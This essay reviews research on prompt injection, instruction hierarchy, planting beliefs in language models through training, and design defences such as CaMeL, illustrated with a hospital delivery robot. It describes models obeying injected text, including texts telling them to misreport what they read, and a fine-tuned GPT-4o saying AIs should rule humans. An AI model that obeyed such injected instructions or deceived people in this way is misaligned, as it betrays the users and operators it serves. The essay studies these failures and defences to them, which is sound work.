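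A model's separation score is based on putting the same question both in the data and among the instructions, where the model should answer it. The score is the share of the questions answered among the instructions that the model leaves unanswered in the data. If it answers 90 questions among the instructions and still answers 60 of those in the data, its score is 30/90, or 33%.

Nine models scored between 13.3% and 73.2%, and the larger ones did no better. Specifying in the prompt which part was data raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%. Fine-tuning raised the average for the other models to 95.5%, but they then answered only 50% of the questions they were supposed to answer, down from 67.8%. Training a model to ignore misplaced instructions may therefore also make it ignore instructions it should follow.

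The best models have improved a great deal since then. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on two sorts of conflict. In one, a user asks for something that the operator's standing instructions forbid. In the other, the user sets a task, and a document or web page that the model reads along the way contains an instruction of its own. These are some of the results, as the percentage of conflicts in which the model kept to the instruction with higher priority:

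| Model | Operator against user | User against text the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

The averages combine very different refusal rates for different kinds of instruction. Models refused 94.0% of the time when a text told them to close other people's support tickets, but only 45.4% of the time when it told them to misreport what they had read. A robot with these refusal rates would rarely obey a notice telling it to unlock a cupboard, but it might well obey one telling it to say falsely to a nurse that the cupboard was full.

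A detailed warning in the standing instructions helped some models far more than others. It raised Grok 4.20's score on the second kind of conflict from 31.0% to 88.9% and left Qwen 3 235B at about 5%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes in this part of the test, but a fixed set of cases can't show how a model would do against someone who studied it and kept trying.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee perfect separation. Suppose that trusted and untrusted text are equally common, and that we try to tell from the model's internal activity which kind it is processing. Even the best possible method will then be wrong with probability

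> ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV measures how far apart the two kinds of activity are, from 0 if they look the same to 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, the method would still be wrong 1% of the time.

The formula is standard, so the argument depends on whether the two kinds of activity overlap. They must overlap at the start, because a word such as "write" gets the same embedding whoever wrote it. But a model's decisions depend on its later layers, where the surrounding text has already changed each word's representation, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap there without proving it. The assumption is plausible for current models, though a different architecture could perhaps make it false. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes an architecture meant to keep instructions and data apart inside the model.

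Even perfect separation would not give a model goal autonomy. Castelfranchi's double filter would let a robot act on a note asking for a blanket if it believed the note and bringing one served its own goals. The ideal model on these tests does not act on the note, because the note has no authority, and does what the operator and the user say, so it has learned only what the obedient robot needed to know, which is whom to obey.

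### Keeping track of who said what

A prompt can record where information came from. If it contains "the cleaning robot reports that the east lift is broken", the model has access to the source of that report as long as the text remains in the prompt.

Models can also represent a claim without accepting it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) examines what happens when a model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red. A capable model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks and "red" when asked about the cup. One part of its internal activity holds the colour that someone has in mind, while another selects between that person's view and reality. In five families of models, this ability appeared as size increased from about 3 billion to 7 billion weights. It resembles Paglieri and Castelfranchi's distinction between storing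 a datum and believing it.

Language models are less reliable at identifying the speaker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) finds that they rely more on a passage's style than on the label marking its source.

An agent also has to judge whether a source deserves belief. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein (2024) gave models controversial questions along with web pages that argued for opposite answers. A page's relevance to the question influenced the models most. Features that people tend to look for, such as scientific references or a neutral tone, made little difference. These models are now old, and current ones may do better. But a robot with this weakness would believe the cleaning robot's message, which is entirely about the east lift, over an engineer's long report that mentions the lift once. Castelfranchi listed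 relevance and credibility as separate guarantees of control over belief, but these models largely used relevance in place of credibility.

A model keeps what it learns in training without any such label. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) show that this matters in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They trained six versions of each of ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions used for each version all came from a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable, but hardly ever stated it. The models then answered a questionnaire with six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. On questions unlike those used in training, such as how to cope with a problem or explain an event, the share of replies that fitted the trained belief rose from 16.7% to between 31% and 41%.

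Wu and colleagues then presented the same sentences in different forms. In one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the trained belief gained 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. An agent with a proper record of sources would have learned something about Sam without changing its view of itself. The framing had some effect, as models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam slightly more than those about themselves. But they also changed their judgements about Jordan, who had never appeared in the training text.

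This makes it hard to remove the false beliefs a liar has introduced. If the hospital has fine-tuned a model on the cleaning contractor's reports, the hospital has no list of the beliefs the model got from him. It could restore a copy of the model from before the training, but it would lose whatever else the model had learned since. Or it could try to train away each falsehood it discovers.

### What changes along with a belief

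In Paglieri and Castelfranchi's model of goals, an agent that believes it is incompetent at something doesn't go ahead with it. Wu and colleagues found a link of this kind when they gave their models factual questions that the models had answered correctly. Models trained to react as if they were incapable were about three to six times as likely to reply "I don't know" as those trained on the opposite belief. The belief affected what the models were willing to try, as Castelfranchi's account would predict. But its effect was far too broad, since pessimism about a late bus is no reason to doubt that one knows the capital of France.

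In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) asked how deeply a model believes a fact that someone has implanted. They tested whether the model uses the fact in reasoning several steps removed from it, whether it stands by the fact when challenged, and whether probes find that it represents the fact in the same way as facts it really knows. Training on many invented documents that took the fact for granted often produced deep belief, while stating the fact in the prompt or directly editing a few weights did not.

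Suppose a hospital trained its robot's model on made-up memos and maintenance logs, all of which assumed that the east lift can't carry more than 50 kilos. If the robot came to believe this deeply, it would take heavy crates to the west lift, allow more time for the linen round and repeat the limit when a porter questioned it, even if its instructions didn't mention the limit. So a trained belief can have many of the right connections to plans and other beliefs, although no one programmed them.

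Slocum and colleagues also found that facts that contradict basic knowledge of the world stayed fragile, and that the model represented them differently from real knowledge. This seems to be the closest thing training has to a belief filter. A model's existing knowledge gives it some resistance to absurd claims, but little to the plausible lies a competent liar will choose.

Training can also change how a model behaves in ways that no belief about the world seems to explain. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't disclose them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AIs should rule over humans, while the original model gave none. This broad change did not appear when the users in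 the training examples asked for such code to teach a class on security.

By the 1998 definition, GPT-4o was not goal-autonomous from the people who trained it, because they didn't persuade it of anything and the new behaviour served no goal it already had. The case resembles the nurse and her tidy desk, except that she got the preference she was rewarding, while Betley and colleagues got much more than they trained for. The comparison with the security class still suggests that the reasons behind an action matter. Training on flawed code written for a student had different effects from training on flawed code written for an unsuspecting customer, although the code looked the same.

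The way a belief or habit spreads may be partly predictable. Wu and colleagues based their predictions on a theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, which holds that people's beliefs about themselves shape what they notice, how they explain events and whether they try. Their models shifted in the predicted directions. On questions from Betley and colleagues' work, these models gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models with broader misalignment.

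One could answer that training gives a model its built-in goals, which the definition exempts. This works for pre-training, when there is arguably no agent yet. It works less well when the supplier fine-tunes a model again in June after it has been running the hospital's deliveries since January. By then the model already had something like preferences, and the supplier bypassed them, as the technician with the radio did.

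### Judging beliefs by what a model does

Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it has them and acts rationally. On this view, how the system stores anything doesn't matter, so looking for stores and labels may have been a mistake.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the predictive part of this view. For each of 500 medical cases, they asked a model 16 questions about whether the patient had kidney disease. Some asked for a probability, some asked for a decision about testing, and some offered a bet. They did the same for players in a game of hidden roles and for the results of social science experiments. They estimated a model's degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, from some of its answers and used it to predict the others.

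For highly capable models, the method ordered pairs of cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions also held up fairly well for subjects and kinds of question that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the method. Weaker models were much less predictable. Because one number can replace many separate facts about how a model will answer, "belief" seems a useful word for it, which it was not for Shoham's light switch.

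We could then remove the storage requirements from Castelfranchi's account, leaving an account of how an agent's beliefs and goals respond to others. To test a model, we could keep a case the same, change who reports the evidence, and check whether the model's degree of belief changes as much as the source's credibility warrants. We could also offer the model a reward for believing something and check whether its degree of belief stays the same, as Pascal's law requires. Smolin and Wilder ran neither test, though their method would suit both. The tests would need to include many unusual situations, because agents that work very differently can behave alike in ordinary ones.

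There is also some doubt about whose beliefs these are. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. So on one run the robot might decide that the lift is probably broken, and on the next that it probably works, with the same weights and evidence. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it is sometimes better to attribute a belief to a particular run than to the model. Anyone asking whether the robot controls its beliefs would first have to say whether "the robot" means the model or a particular run.

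### Building the separation outside the model

An engineer who can't find the four conditions inside a model can try to supply them with ordinary software around it. Older symbolic agents have the advantage that they can justify an action by sharing their view of the world, their goals and their plan, as Agiollo, Calegari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intelligent Agents from Symbolic to Neurosymbolic Systems*. But these agents also tend to be slow and to cope badly with the real world, so people want to combine them with models that have learned from data.

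Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) describe a system of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two language models and conventional software. The first model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The second extracts facts from documents and messages but can't take any action. The conventional software runs the program, labels each piece of data with its source and who may see it, and checks these labels against a set of rules before taking any action.

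Suppose the dispatcher tells the robot to take saline to whichever ward has the least. The first model writes the steps: read the stock reports, find the lowest figure, and deliver there. If a report contains an order to unlock the pharmacy, the order has no effect, because unlocking the pharmacy isn't one of the steps and a report can't add steps. This protection doesn't depend on how the second model responds to the order. Pant and colleagues therefore exempt systems from their limit if something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

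CaMeL loses some ability in exchange for its guarantees. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as handling email and making bank transfers, it completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for a system without the guarantees. Some jobs are hard to plan before reading anything. If the dispatcher says "do whatever the ward sister's note asks", the steps depend on the note, which the planning model isn't allowed to see. Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date.

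CaMeL restores a good part of what Castelfranchi's account requires. It separates the plan from the information, checks each action, and records where the data came from. But it labels only the data that pass through the system, not what either model learned in training. It also doesn't judge whether a report is true. If the cleaning robot falsely tells the robot that ward 2 has run out of saline, the robot will follow its steps correctly and set off for ward 2. A rule could tell it to ignore stock figures from cleaning robots, but then the person who wrote the rule, rather than the robot, would have judged the source.

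The dispatcher's own request goes straight to the planning model, and none of these checks tests whether it serves any goal of the robot's. The design makes it much harder for other people whose messages the robot reads to command it, but the robot still obeys the dispatcher as readily as before.
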